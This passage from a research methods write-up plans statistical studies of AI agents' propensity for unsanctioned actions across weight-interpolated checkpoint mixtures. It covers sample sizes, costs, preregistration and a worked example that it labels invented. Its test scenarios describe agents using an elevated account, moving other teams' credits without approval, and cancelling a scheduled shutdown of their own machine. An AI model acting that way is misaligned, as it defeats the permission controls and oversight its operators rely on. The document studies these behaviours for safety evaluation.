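The calculation starts with two choices. The significance level is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and researchers usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, usually 80%. For true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of rollouts per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. With rates of 10% and 20%, this is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes a similar formula, along with a simulation for cases where the same items are hard for both models.

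Smaller gaps between the two models' rates require many more rollouts. Telling a rate of 3% from 12% takes about 130 rollouts per model, telling 5% from 10% takes 430, and telling 1% from 2% takes 2,300.

If the 196 rollouts came from 196 different scenarios, the calculation could stop here. Most studies run each scenario several times, and a scenario that tempts a model once will probably tempt it again. The within-scenario correlation ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios. It is 0 if every scenario has the same rate, and 1 if the model always acts in some scenarios and never in the others. With m rollouts per scenario, the required number grows by the design effect,

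1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 rollouts per scenario and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The researcher then needs about 940 rollouts per model (196 × 4.8), spread over 47 scenarios.

A correlation of 0.2 may be optimistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 for two OpenAI models with web search, each run 64 times on every question of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. At those values, each model would need between 1,300 and 3,100 rollouts. These correlations are for correct answers. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for unsanctioned actions, but it could easily be high. For example, a model that uses the elevated account half the time in one scenario out of five, and never in the others, has an average rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.44.

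Ignoring the correlation makes results look much more precise than they are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. That is equivalent to losing about eight-ninths of the sample.

For a fixed number of rollouts, it is therefore better to use more scenarios and run each one fewer times. If ρ is 0.2, four rollouts in each of 100 scenarios give a standard error 57% lower than 40 rollouts in each of 10. With fewer than about 40 scenarios, no number of rollouts would give 80% power to tell a 10% rate from a 20% rate, because the choice of scenarios alone would leave too much uncertainty. The researcher could instead claim only that the rates differ in the particular scenarios tested, which would take about 160 rollouts per model.

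### Using the same scenarios at every λ

A tempting scenario is probably tempting for several mixtures. If all of them face the same scenarios, the researcher can compare the models within each scenario, and much of the variation between scenarios cancels out. Let r be the correlation between the two models' true rates across scenarios. If their rates vary by similar amounts, the design effect becomes

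1 − ρ + mρ(1 − r).

The table shows the rollouts per model needed to tell 10% from 20%, with ρ = 0.2 and an assumed r of 0.8.

| Rollouts per scenario | Different scenarios for each model | Same scenarios for both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 (196 scenarios) | 165 (165 scenarios) |
| 5 | 353 (71 scenarios) | 196 (40 scenarios) |
| 20 | 941 (47 scenarios) | 314 (16 scenarios) |

Miller calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance. In an example where two models' question scores have a correlation of 0.5, Miller reports a reduction of one third, but the paper's formula gives one half. The reduction depends on the correlation, r, which may be lower for the two endpoints than for neighbouring mixtures. The last cell of the table may be inaccurate, because the normal approximation is unreliable with only 16 scenarios.

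Fitting a single trend across the mixtures further reduces the number of rollouts needed. Suppose the rate rises linearly from 10% at λ = 0 to 20% at λ = 1, and the researcher tests 11 evenly spaced mixtures. Because every mixture helps to estimate the rise, the paired design with 20 rollouts per scenario needs between 140 and 230 rollouts per mixture instead of about 310. The higher figure applies if the rate rises more steeply with λ in some scenarios than in others, since adding mixtures does not average out that difference.

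A straight-line fit can show that the propensity rises overall, but not whether it rises suddenly or peaks in the middle. Showing that the mixture at λ = 0.5 lies ten points above the average of the endpoints takes about three-quarters as many rollouts per model as detecting a ten-point gap between the endpoints. The researcher should plan that test in advance, because looking for a difference between any two of 11 mixtures means making 55 comparisons. *evalci* can correct for this with Holm's procedure, which requires the smallest of the 55 p-values to be below 0.05/55, or about 0.0009. Meeting that threshold takes about 430 independent rollouts per model instead of 196.

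### What 76 prompts can settle

In the Olmo 3 checkpoint study, 16 of the 76 prompts changed label between SFT and the final model, 13 in the direction of the decline and 3 in the other (two-sided p-value of about 0.02). If one of the 13 had changed in the other direction, the p-value would have been about 0.08. With this many labels changing, 76 prompts give 80% power only for differences of roughly 15 points, and the observed decline was 13 points. Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the benchmark limits their statistical power.

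The evidence for the peak at step 200 is weaker. Compared with SFT, 22 prompts had become flagged and 6 had become unflagged, which on its own gives a p-value of about 0.004. But this was the most extreme of 15 comparisons with SFT. Holm's procedure multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.06. This correction is a little too strict because all the comparisons share the same SFT results.

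The peak is also about as high as chance would produce. The flagged rate averaged 38% over the ten checkpoints from DPO to step 450. If the true rate had been 38% throughout, each reading would typically have differed from it by about five points, and the highest of ten independent readings would have averaged about 45%, close to the 46% measured at step 200.

Greedy decoding, which sets the temperature (the setting for randomness) to 0 so that the model always picks its likeliest token, does not avoid the need for repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested DeepSWE-preview, a coding agent, on 500 software issues. Results still varied between runs at temperature 0, because small numerical differences in the inference software can change an early token and, with it, the agent's later actions. Greedy decoding can also change the behaviour under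 study. With a simple scaffold, the agent solved 31.4% of the issues at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another drawback is that greedy decoding can increase the variance between questions, which resampling cannot reduce. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions on which a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1, always taking the likelier answer triples this variance.

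A carefully designed set of questions can detect smaller changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used 30 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or access than its task requires. Each question had six paraphrases, and every model answered each paraphrase twice. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, it gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, and the questions could detect a shift of about 3 points. Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning and Llama 3.1 8B gave more varied answers, and the smallest detectable shifts were about 6.5 to 11 points. Detecting a 5-point shift in those cases would take 50 to 140 questions.

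The judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's comparisons, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a more consistent judge. More questions would not, however, correct for a judge whose errors change with λ.

### The price of a rollout

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The table uses that average to estimate the cost of the designs above.

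| Design, with 11 mixtures | Rollouts per mixture | Total rollouts | Cost at $1.84 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rollout per scenario, different scenarios | 200 | 2,200 | $4,000 |
| 20 per scenario, different scenarios | 940 | 10,340 | $19,000 |
| 20 per scenario, same scenarios | 310 | 3,410 | $6,300 |
| The same, with one straight trend | 140–230 | 1,540–2,530 | $2,800–$4,700 |

Costs vary widely between tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports median costs on the same leaderboard ranging from $0.18 for a competitive programming problem to $3.26 for a software issue. At those prices, 10,340 rollouts would cost between $1,900 and $34,000. More recent prices for software issues are similar to the leaderboard average. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass over 500 issues with three frontier models cost between $715 and $935 in June 2026,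 or $1.43 to $1.87 per issue.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, argues that evaluation costs now limit who can study AI agents. It estimates that repeating every run on the leaderboard eight times would raise the bill from $40,000 to $320,000, and says that academic groups, AI safety institutes and journalists trying to evaluate frontier agents now run out of money before they reach technical limits. These costs do limit the ranking of many commercial models across many benchmarks, but eight repetitions of the leaderboard would take about 174,000 rollouts, 17 times as many as the most expensive design in the table.

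The article's other example, the Pythia project, is closer to interpolation. Pythia released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 small language models, and researchers who studied evaluation costs noted that testing every checkpoint could cost more than pretraining. Interpolation raises costs in the same way, because each added λ is another model to test in full.

### Running open models

Researchers have to run a new mixture themselves, because no company sells access to it. They pay by the GPU hour instead of by the token, so the cost depends on how fully they use the GPU. An agent often waits for a command to finish, so the software should run many rollouts at once to keep the GPU busy.

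The leaderboard's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per rollout. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens in 60,000 rollouts, or about 426,000 per rollout. The estimates below multiply each per-rollout figure by 10,340 rollouts and use Hugging Face's price of $2.50 per hour for an H100 GPU. The speeds are assumptions and include both the tokens the model reads and those it writes.

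| Model size | H100s | Assumed tokens per second, all GPUs together | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1 | 10,000 | 33–120 | $80–$310 |
| 32B | 2 | 4,000 | 165–610 | $410–$1,500 |
| 671B | 24 | 6,000 | 1,300–4,900 | $3,300–$12,000 |

A researcher should replace the assumed speeds with measurements from a short pilot. If the 32B model ran at a tenth of the assumed speed, its rollouts would cost $4,100 to $15,000, still less than the $19,000 estimate. Running the mixtures in 32 bits to avoid rounding could easily double the cost. The cost could also be lower, because the token counts probably include an agent's earlier history again at every step, and software that caches its work on that history can avoid reprocessing most of it.

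Judging adds a smaller cost. Kapoor and colleagues list GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens. If each transcript had 30,000 tokens, the input for GPT-5 to judge all 10,340 would cost about $390, roughly the same as the low estimate for running the 32B model. Checking the scheduler's log for the elevated account would cost almost nothing.

### Why a shorter benchmark can mislead

Researchers have found ways to run ordinary benchmarks with much less computation. One analysis of a large language-model benchmark cut its computation by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, Hugging Face gives a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Agent benchmarks start with fewer tasks, and each remaining task still requires a long rollout.

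Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The remaining tasks ranked agents almost as the full benchmark did, but predicted their actual scores much less accurately when the scaffold changed. Ndzomga recommends against using the method for claims about absolute capability. The method also needs full results from about five to ten agents to choose the tasks.

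An interpolation study would use the same scaffold for every mixture, which avoids the change of scaffold. But it would need to measure more than the ranking of the mixtures. In three of the four invented curves from the start, the rate of unsanctioned actions never falls as λ rises, so a test that only ranks mixtures could not distinguish a gradual increase from a sudden threshold. Nor could it show whether propensity falls before competence.

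Selecting scenarios by their rate of unsanctioned actions would also distort the measured rate. Suppose a model uses the elevated account half the time in 20 scenarios and never in another 80. Its average rate is 10%, but the filter would keep only the first 20 scenarios, where the rate is 50%. The filter would also discard scenarios where only one mixture takes unsanctioned actions, because the average over all mixtures would be low. A random subset of scenarios, fixed in advance and used at every λ, gives a less precise average than the full set but does not bias it.

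### Stopping early and choosing λ in stages

Shi and colleagues shortened runs instead of reducing the number of tasks. They trained classifiers on earlier agents' runs to predict whether a new agent would succeed at a task, and stopped a run once confidence in the prediction was high enough. On three benchmarks, this saved 13% to 26% of steps. The predictions were correct 89% to 97% of the time, and agents' measured success rates shifted by one or two percentage points on average.

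Stopping runs early would be risky when measuring propensity. In one example, the agent made the correct change at step 23 and went on testing until step 45. Stopping at step 23 would record the right result for the task but miss any unsanctioned actions afterwards. An agent that is about to fail may also be more likely to take a shortcut. Training a classifier for unsanctioned actions instead would require many labelled examples, which the study would first have to collect.

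If the researcher only needs to know whether an agent tries the elevated account, a safer rule is for the software to stop the run as soon as the agent tries it. But if agents try it in 12% of runs, stopping those runs halfway through would save only about 6% of the steps, and the researcher could not measure task completion in them.

Stopping the whole study early, however, requires a rule set in advance. If a researcher tests for a difference after each fifth of the rollouts and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

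Choosing the values of λ in stages saves more. A researcher could start with 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the largest change comes between 0.5 and 0.75, adding 0.55, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7 locates it to within 0.05 using nine mixtures. An even grid with that spacing would need 21 mixtures, which is 11,280 more rollouts at 940 per mixture.

Kaplan did something similar when fine-tuning models on medical advice with different shares of harmful answers. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, its measured self-interest did not detectably change at shares up to 75%, but it had clearly risen at 100%. Kaplan then trained models at 90%, 95% and 99% and found the change already present at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same models changed steadily as the share increased, with a shift of 15 points at 50%. A researcher should therefore repeat the coarse grid if the reasoning setting changes.

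A coarse grid can miss a narrow peak between two of its points. Testing the cheap written scenarios on a finer grid would reduce this risk somewhat. The first round also tends to exaggerate the largest change, because the researcher selects the interval where the measured change was largest, so the mixtures at both ends of that interval need fresh rollouts. Rerunning them also helps to detect differences in equipment, since Kaplan's measurements of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

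### What cost does and does not rule out

Computing costs do not explain why no one has studied a 7B or 32B model with about ten mixtures. Bjarnason and colleagues, an academic group in Stockholm, hosted two 32B models themselves and ran them on software tasks about 40,000 times, nearly four times the 10,340 rollouts estimated here. The models were Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, which its developers made from Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning for agentic coding. These two models could serve as the endpoints of an interpolation study, but the group measured only whether the agents solved their tasks.

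Cost is a better explanation for the lack of larger studies. A 671B model needs about 24 GPUs at once, which most university groups would struggle to obtain even if they could pay for the hours. Rare behaviour is expensive to measure in a model of any size. With a design effect of 4.8, distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 11,000 rollouts per model. For 11 mixtures, that is 122,000 rollouts, or about $225,000 at the leaderboard's average price. Self-hosting a 32B model might reduce the cost to between $5,000 and $18,000, but the design would also need more than 550 scenarios.

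Testing several pairs would help account for chance differences between training runs, but it would also cost more. A week of small-scale agentic RL costs roughly $2,700, so four new runs would cost about $11,000. This is far more than the estimated cost of testing 7B or 32B mixtures from any one of them.

The largest expense for a modest study is probably the researchers' time. Kapoor and colleagues say that before they built shared software for the task, setting up a single existing benchmark could take a person-week. Propensity scenarios also need revision and checks that each mixture can use both the official route and the shortcut. Building 47 scenarios at one day each would take more than two months of full-time work, while the rollouts on a 7B model might cost a few hundred dollars.

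## A minimal convincing study, step by step

The study proposed below could test whether mixing weakens a disposition more than it weakens an agent's skill. It would use two matched pairs, six values of λ for each pair, and about 36,000 rollouts in total. Most of the protocol follows published experiments, but the pass marks and the measure comparing propensity with competence are new.

### The claim to test

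The claim is that moving back from the final model toward its ancestor lowers the conditional rate of unsanctioned action (the rate once the agent has seen the opportunity) faster than it lowers task success. The researcher first has to define "faster", because the choice of scale alone can produce the effect.

Suppose unsanctioned action rises from 4% at λ = 0 to 16% at λ = 1, task success rises from 50% to 80%, and the log odds of both rise linearly with λ. At λ = 0.5 the rates are 8.2% and 66.7%. In log odds, the mixture keeps half of each rise. In percentage points, it keeps 35% of the rise in unsanctioned action and 56% of the rise in task success, so it looks as if mixing reduces unsanctioned action more than task success.

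The comparison should therefore use log odds. If y(λ) is the log odds of an outcome at λ, the share of the rise that a mixture keeps is

s(λ) = [y(λ) − y(0)] / [y(1) − y(0)],

and the separation gap is

gap(λ) = s(λ) for task success − s(λ) for unsanctioned action.

The claim becomes gap(0.5) > 0. Choosing λ = 0.5 in advance stops the researcher from picking whichever mixture looks best. The test applies only if both outcomes clearly rise between the endpoints, because otherwise the formula divides by a number near zero.

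The researcher can also predict whether unsanctioned action will rise. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an SFT checkpoint predicts which alignment-relevant behaviours a model will show, but reinforcement learning can dramatically change how common they are. The report uses a formula from population genetics. If a behaviour appears in a share π of rollouts, and those rollouts score Ā above the average for their task, each batch of training raises the behaviour's log-weight by κη × π × Ā, where κη is a constant for the training recipe. The log-weight of a shortcut that appears in 20% of rollouts would therefore grow ten times as fast as that of a shortcut that appears in 2% and has the same Ā.

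Estimating π and Ā takes only a few dozen groups of scored rollouts from the earlier endpoint. If rollouts that use the elevated account score no better than others, the formula predicts little change. The estimate requires the original tasks and rewards, so it is easier to make for Olmo 3 than for Code World Model (CWM).

### Models and comparisons

The first pair is CWM after SFT and after reinforcement learning, which included agentic coding. The second is Olmo 3 Instruct 7B after DPO and after RLVR. Starting the Olmo comparison at the SFT model would mix the effect of RLVR with that of DPO, which can be large. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found that Olmo 3 gave harmful responses to a set of roleplay prompts 39.3% of the time after SFT and 70.0% after DPO.

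For each pair, the researcher builds mixtures at λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1 and checks them on harmless material. Including 0.9 helps detect any sharp change close to the final model, where Hu and colleagues' Gemma mixtures lost most of their toxicity safeguard.

Three random-direction models show whether any weight change of the same size would have the same effect. Each is the final model plus the real weight changes, shuffled within each tensor and scaled to match the distance between the λ = 1 and λ = 0.5 models.

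An SFT-only model helps separate the effect of rewards from the effect of practice. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) cautions that comparing public checkpoints from different stages does not isolate the effect of one training objective. The same applies to a matched pair, because reinforcement learning also gives the model new tasks to practise. The researcher can therefore fine-tune a copy of the earlier checkpoint on the final model's successful rollouts, leaving out any that broke a rule.

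*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) used a similar method on Llama 3.3 70B. Its training examples contained instructions, tool calls and tool results but no written reasoning, so the model learned to act like an agent trained by reinforcement learning without learning a particular way to think about its situation. As the title suggests, removing harmful actions may not keep a disposition out of the training data, so a high rate of unsanctioned action in the SFT-only model would be harder to interpret than a low one.

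For Olmo, the study also tests two real checkpoints from the RLVR run against the mixtures nearest to them on the line.

### Environments and rollouts

Each of three environments has a working official route and a shortcut:

- In the cluster task, the agent can request more quota or use the elevated account.
- In the credits task, it can ask for approval or move another team's cloud credits without it.
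- In the shutdown task, it can hand over an unfinished job or cancel the scheduled shutdown of its machine.

Every environment has 20 scenarios with different companies, deadlines and wording. The researcher switches goal conflict on and off. The system prompt gives the agent a goal in both settings, but the company's messages reveal in only one of them that its leaders have abandoned that goal. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when goal instructions and goal conflicts had a clear effect on unsanctioned behaviour, they changed it in the expected direction in 92% of cases. Varying whether the action would achieve anything had a much less consistent effect, so it would be a riskier choice for a small study.

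| Version of each scenario | Rollouts per scenario (conflict off + on) | Rollouts per mixture | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed start, opportunity in view | 8 + 8 | 960 | Unsanctioned action |
| Shortcut removed | 4 + 4 | 480 | Task success by the official route |
| Shortcut permitted and requested | 1 + 1 | 120 | Ability to use the shortcut |
| Complete rollout | 2 + 2 | 240 | Whether the agent finds the opportunity |

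The fixed starts follow a method called checkpoint handoff, used in *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026). One checkpoint acts first. The state it reached is then restored, with the same history and remaining budget, and an SFT model and a reinforcement-learned model each continue from there. *Reach or Solve?* tested one pair of models on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. By the end of its budget, the reinforcement-learned model had reached states two actions from success about six times as often as the SFT model.

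Their results also depend heavily on which runs are counted. Over all episodes, replacing the SFT model with the reinforcement-learned one for the last steps helped more when the reinforcement-learned model had also taken the first steps. Among only the episodes that reached the handoff, it helped less in that case, though the error range was wide. The main analysis should therefore use identical starts for every mixture instead of whichever rollouts happened to find the shortcut.

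Half of the openings should come from each endpoint, cut just before any unsanctioned step. The earlier endpoint may need many attempts to produce its half.

In a separate conversation, the study also tests whether each mixture can state the access rule after reading the scenario's files, to catch rule-breaking that comes from forgetting. Reinforcement learning can weaken recall. *Decodable In-Context State* followed one Olmo 3 RL-Zero coding run over 2,400 steps, and at one memory load the model's recall fell from 59% to 51%.

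Testing six mixtures from both pairs takes 21,600 rollouts. The four comparison models per pair and the two Olmo checkpoints need only the first two versions, which adds 14,400. At the speeds assumed in the earlier cost estimates, all 36,000 rollouts would cost $800 to $3,000 in GPU time.

### Registering the plan

The researcher should publish the plan before the main runs, because one of the many possible analyses could easily look impressive by chance. The researcher could calculate the gap at any of four intermediate mixtures, in any of three environments or their average, in either of two conflict settings or their average, and in percentage points or log odds, which makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 96 ways.

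Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, demonstrates the problem with anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates toward it. Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and analysis choices, the measured effect ranged from the reverse of anchoring to an effect stronger than is typical in people. Vaccaro proposes a registration template for such experiments. Applied to this study, it would require:

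- the hash (digital fingerprint) of each endpoint's files, the values of λ and the numerical precision
- the exact prompts, sampling settings and limits on steps and tokens
- the history of the pilot, including the prompts and models the researcher tried and dropped
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for a verdict
- the judge's version and instructions, and how to settle disagreements
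- the treatment of refusals and unreadable runs
- a list of which analyses test the claim and which only explore the data.

The template allows the design to change in stages if the researcher writes the rules beforehand. For example, the researcher could specify that if both CWM endpoints take the shortcut in fewer than 2% of pilot runs, the official request will take a day instead of an hour.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) adds a limit on invalid outputs. If a model exceeds it, the researcher drops that model and moves to the next eligible one. In this study, the researcher could plan to move the main test to λ = 0.75 if more than 10% of runs at λ = 0.5 are unusable. The published results would still include the failed mixture.

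Critics argue that preregistration has little value when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easier to try many versions without reporting them. A stronger objection is that a researcher can try the versions first and then register only the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking* offers the partial solution of registering a test on a model that its developer has not yet released. The equivalent here would be to register a rule for choosing the next public matched pair. The test would provide excellent evidence, but matched pairs are so scarce that the wait could be long.

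The plan also needs a rule for deviations. Järviniemi and colleagues listed theirs and explained how much each one mattered. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) set a stricter rule for its fourth study, that any recorded deviation would make every claim "descriptive only", and applied it to its own results. A reasonable compromise is to apply the strict rule to changes in the outcome, the main value of λ or the exclusions, and to list other deviations.

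### The regression

For unsanctioned action, the main regression is

log[P/(1 − P)] = a(E) + b(λ) + c·F + d(λ)·F,

where P is the probability of an unsanctioned action, E is the environment, and F is −½ without goal conflict and +½ with it. The final model is the point of comparison, so b(1) and d(1) are zero.

- **a(E)** is the final model's log odds of unsanctioned action in environment E, averaged over the two conflict settings. It allows some environments to be more tempting than others.
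- **b(λ)** is the change in log odds from the final model to the mixture at λ, again averaged over the settings. A negative value means that the mixture misbehaves less.
- **c** is the effect of goal conflict on the final model.
- **d(λ)** is the interaction, which shows how the effect of goal conflict at λ differs from its effect on the final model.

The same regression with task success as the outcome gives coefficients b′(λ), and the gap is

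gap(λ) = b(λ)/b(0) − b′(λ)/b′(0).

Each λ needs its own coefficient. A single slope for λ would make every mixture keep a share λ of both rises, so the gap would be zero regardless of the data.

The regression should also let each scenario have its own level of temptation and its own response to λ, which makes it a generalized linear mixed model. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses such models to estimate the difficulty of test items and to separate the sources of variation. Järviniemi and colleagues also considered letting effects vary between environments, but judged that this would take many more than their 11. This study has three environments, so its results apply only to those three.

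A Bayesian version also needs starting assumptions, called priors. Järviniemi and colleagues centred theirs on log odds of −3, a rate of about 5%, and on no effect for each factor. Even a fuller version of their regression captured on average only about half of the predictable variation in a few combinations of model and environment that they checked, so the researcher should publish the raw rates beside the coefficients.

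### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The table shows results for the CWM pair. Each percentage in the first three result columns is based on 480 rollouts. The last two columns show how much of each rise remains in the mixture, measured in log odds.

| λ | Unsanctioned, no conflict (%) | Unsanctioned, conflict (%) | Task success (%) | Rise in unsanctioned action kept (%) | Rise in task success kept (%) |
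|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 40.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 55.0 | 5 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 9.6 | 68.3 | 20 | 66 |
| 0.75 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 76.7 | 55 | 89 |
| 0.9 | 10.2 | 24.0 | 79.2 | 88 | 97 |
| 1 | 12.1 | 27.9 | 80.0 | 100 | 100 |

The registered plan sets five conditions for a verdict of "supported":

1. Unsanctioned action and task success both rise from λ = 0 to λ = 1, with 95% intervals that exclude zero.
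2. With permission, every mixture uses the shortcut in at least 80% of runs.
3. The 95% interval for the gap at λ = 0.5 lies above zero.
4. The gap is positive in each environment.
5. The random-direction models show, on average, less than half of the mixture's drop in unsanctioned action.

For simplicity, the coefficients here come from the totals and ignore differences between scenarios. For unsanctioned action, b(0) is −1.596 and b(0.5) is −1.278, so moving halfway back removes 1.278/1.596, or 80%, of the rise. For task success, b′(0) is −1.792 and b′(0.5) is −0.617, so the same move removes 34% of the rise. The gap between the two is 46 percentage points. Under the correlations assumed in the earlier power calculation, the gap's 95% interval runs from about 13 to 78 points. Under the same assumptions, a study of this size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true gap this large.

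The first and third conditions hold. The second also holds, because the mixtures use the shortcut in 88% to 96% of runs when they have permission. The gap is 52 points in the cluster task, 49 in the credits task and 35 in the shutdown task. The three random-direction models take unsanctioned actions in 18%, 19% and 21% of runs, close to the final model's 20%, so general damage doesn't explain the drop to 6.7%.

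The SFT-only model completes 71% of tasks and takes unsanctioned actions in 7% of runs. This fits the same conclusion, since the model has learned most of the skill but hasn't acquired most of the propensity to take unsanctioned actions.

The interaction estimate is much less certain. Goal conflict multiplies the odds of unsanctioned action by 2.8 in the final model and by 2.7 at λ = 0.5, so d(0.5) is about −0.04. But the interval around d(0.5) is wide enough that the mixture's sensitivity to conflict could be half the final model's or nearly double it. The results show that the mixture misbehaves less, but not that it is as sensitive to conflict as the final model.

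In the Olmo pair, the rate of unsanctioned action is 6.0% at λ = 0 and 6.9% at λ = 1, a difference that chance could easily produce. The first condition fails, so this pair cannot test whether the disposition separates from competence. The overall result is "supported in CWM, untested in Olmo". This is not a replication, and a third pair would be more useful than further rollouts of the first two.

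### Reading other patterns

| Pattern | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A clearly positive gap, shortcut use still high with permission, and little change in the random-direction models | A disposition that is separable from competence along this path |
| A gap whose whole interval lies between −20 and +20 points | A common cause with competence, or a shortcut that simply takes skill |
| Unsanctioned action jumps at the same λ as valid tool calls or closed reasoning blocks | A formatting threshold |
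| Unsanctioned action peaks at an intermediate λ while tool calls remain valid | Restraint that disappears before skill as λ falls |
| Unsanctioned action is clearly higher at λ = 0 than at λ = 1 | Training that reduced the propensity, so that dilution may restore it |
| The random-direction models show the same drop as the mixture | General damage, which is uninformative about dispositions |
| Both endpoints have the same rate, or rates near 0% or 100% | Nothing about separability |

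An interval that includes zero does not by itself support a common cause. In the worked example, the interval extends about 32 points on either side of the estimate, so the true gap could be large even if the measured gap were exactly zero. Narrowing the interval to 20 points on either side would take roughly two and a half times as much information, preferably from new scenarios.

A formatting threshold and a real change in disposition can also occur together. The researcher can check by rerunning the fixed starts near the jump in a plain-text format that all the mixtures handle. If the jump disappears, the format caused it.

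### How the study can go wrong

| Problem | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| Rounding creates a threshold | The jump disappears when the mixtures run in 32 bits |
| The tokenizer or template is wrong | A rebuilt endpoint and the downloaded one respond differently |
| A mixture can't operate the shortcut | It seldom uses the shortcut even with permission |
| A mixture has lost track of the rule | It can't state the rule when asked |
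| The researcher tuned scenarios on one endpoint | The curve is much flatter in scenarios that nobody revised |
| The openings suit some mixtures better | Openings from the two endpoints give different curves |
| The judge's accuracy depends on λ | Its error rates against human labels differ between mixtures |
| The server or its software changed | A repeat run of the final model gives a different rate |
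| There are too few unsanctioned actions | The estimates move a lot when the researcher changes the priors |

Järviniemi and colleagues ran into the last problem and left six of their 23 models out of one comparison because those models' results largely reflected the priors. Some of their fits also gave different answers when run from different starting points, and they kept only the best-fitting runs. An interpolation study should set rules for both cases in advance.

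Test recognition has no dependable sign, because a mixture may recognise a test silently.

Stated motives are also hard to compare across stages of training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that Olmo 3's explanations of its own behaviour became more useful for predicting that behaviour over post-training. If the final model explains its shortcuts more accurately than the earlier one, the two may give different reasons even when their motives are the same. The main outcome should therefore be what the agent did.

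### A cheaper pilot

A pilot needs one small model pair, one environment with 20 scenarios, and four models: mixtures at λ = 0, 0.5 and 1, and one random-direction model. Each model runs each scenario from eight fixed starts, plus four times with the shortcut removed, for a total of 960 rollouts. On a 7B model, these would cost less than $30 at the assumed speeds, though building the scenarios could take weeks.

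Liu and Qian used public pairs that would suit a pilot. Agent-STAR provides SFT and reinforcement-learned agents for travel planning with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and SkillRL provides a 7-billion-parameter pair for ALFWorld. All are Qwen models. The researcher should first confirm that each reinforcement-learned model started from the released SFT model. These agents were trained on narrow tasks and might fail at terminal tasks, so the pilot should use a task close to their training, such as planning a trip under a spending limit that only a manager may raise.

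The pilot can show whether the base model and its reinforcement-learned version can both do the task, whether any unsanctioned behaviour appears, and how similar outcomes are within a scenario. It would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsanctioned behaviour from 5% in the base model to 15% in the reinforcement-learned version.

The pilot can't show separability. If it measured the same 46-point gap as the worked example, the 95% interval would run from about −25 to 117 points. With only three values of λ, it also can't distinguish a threshold from a gradual change, and with only one environment, it can't show whether a result depends on that environment's particular rule. The main study should use new scenarios, because the researcher will have revised the pilot's scenarios after seeing results.

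### What to release

For ordinary mixtures, a recipe is more useful than the weights. Four intermediate CWM mixtures would take 256 GB at two bytes per weight, but anyone can rebuild them from the endpoint hashes, the values of λ, the precision and the merging code. The recipe for the random-direction models also needs the random seeds. Repeating the SFT-only model's training may not give exactly the same weights, so the researcher should publish the original weights if the licence allows it.

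The released transcripts should include failed and unreadable runs, along with the judge's labels, the human labels and the scheduler's logs. Järviniemi and colleagues' public code and transcripts are a good example. Vaccaro points out that open code lets others repeat the final analysis but doesn't show the versions the researcher tried first, so the release should also include the discarded prompts and the pilot results. Researchers could keep a small set of scenarios private for later replications, in case the public ones end up in future models' training data.

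Existing checklists help with general reporting. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes a standard format for evaluation results, and *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, sets out principles for disclosure. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide for language models. Evaluations of agents need more than these documents cover. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves agentic evaluations out of its best-practice document because they raise further questions about reliability, scaffolds and sandboxes, although it says many of the document's practices still apply to them. None of these documents deals specifically with mixtures, so the researcher would have to add the merge recipe and the results of the merge checks.

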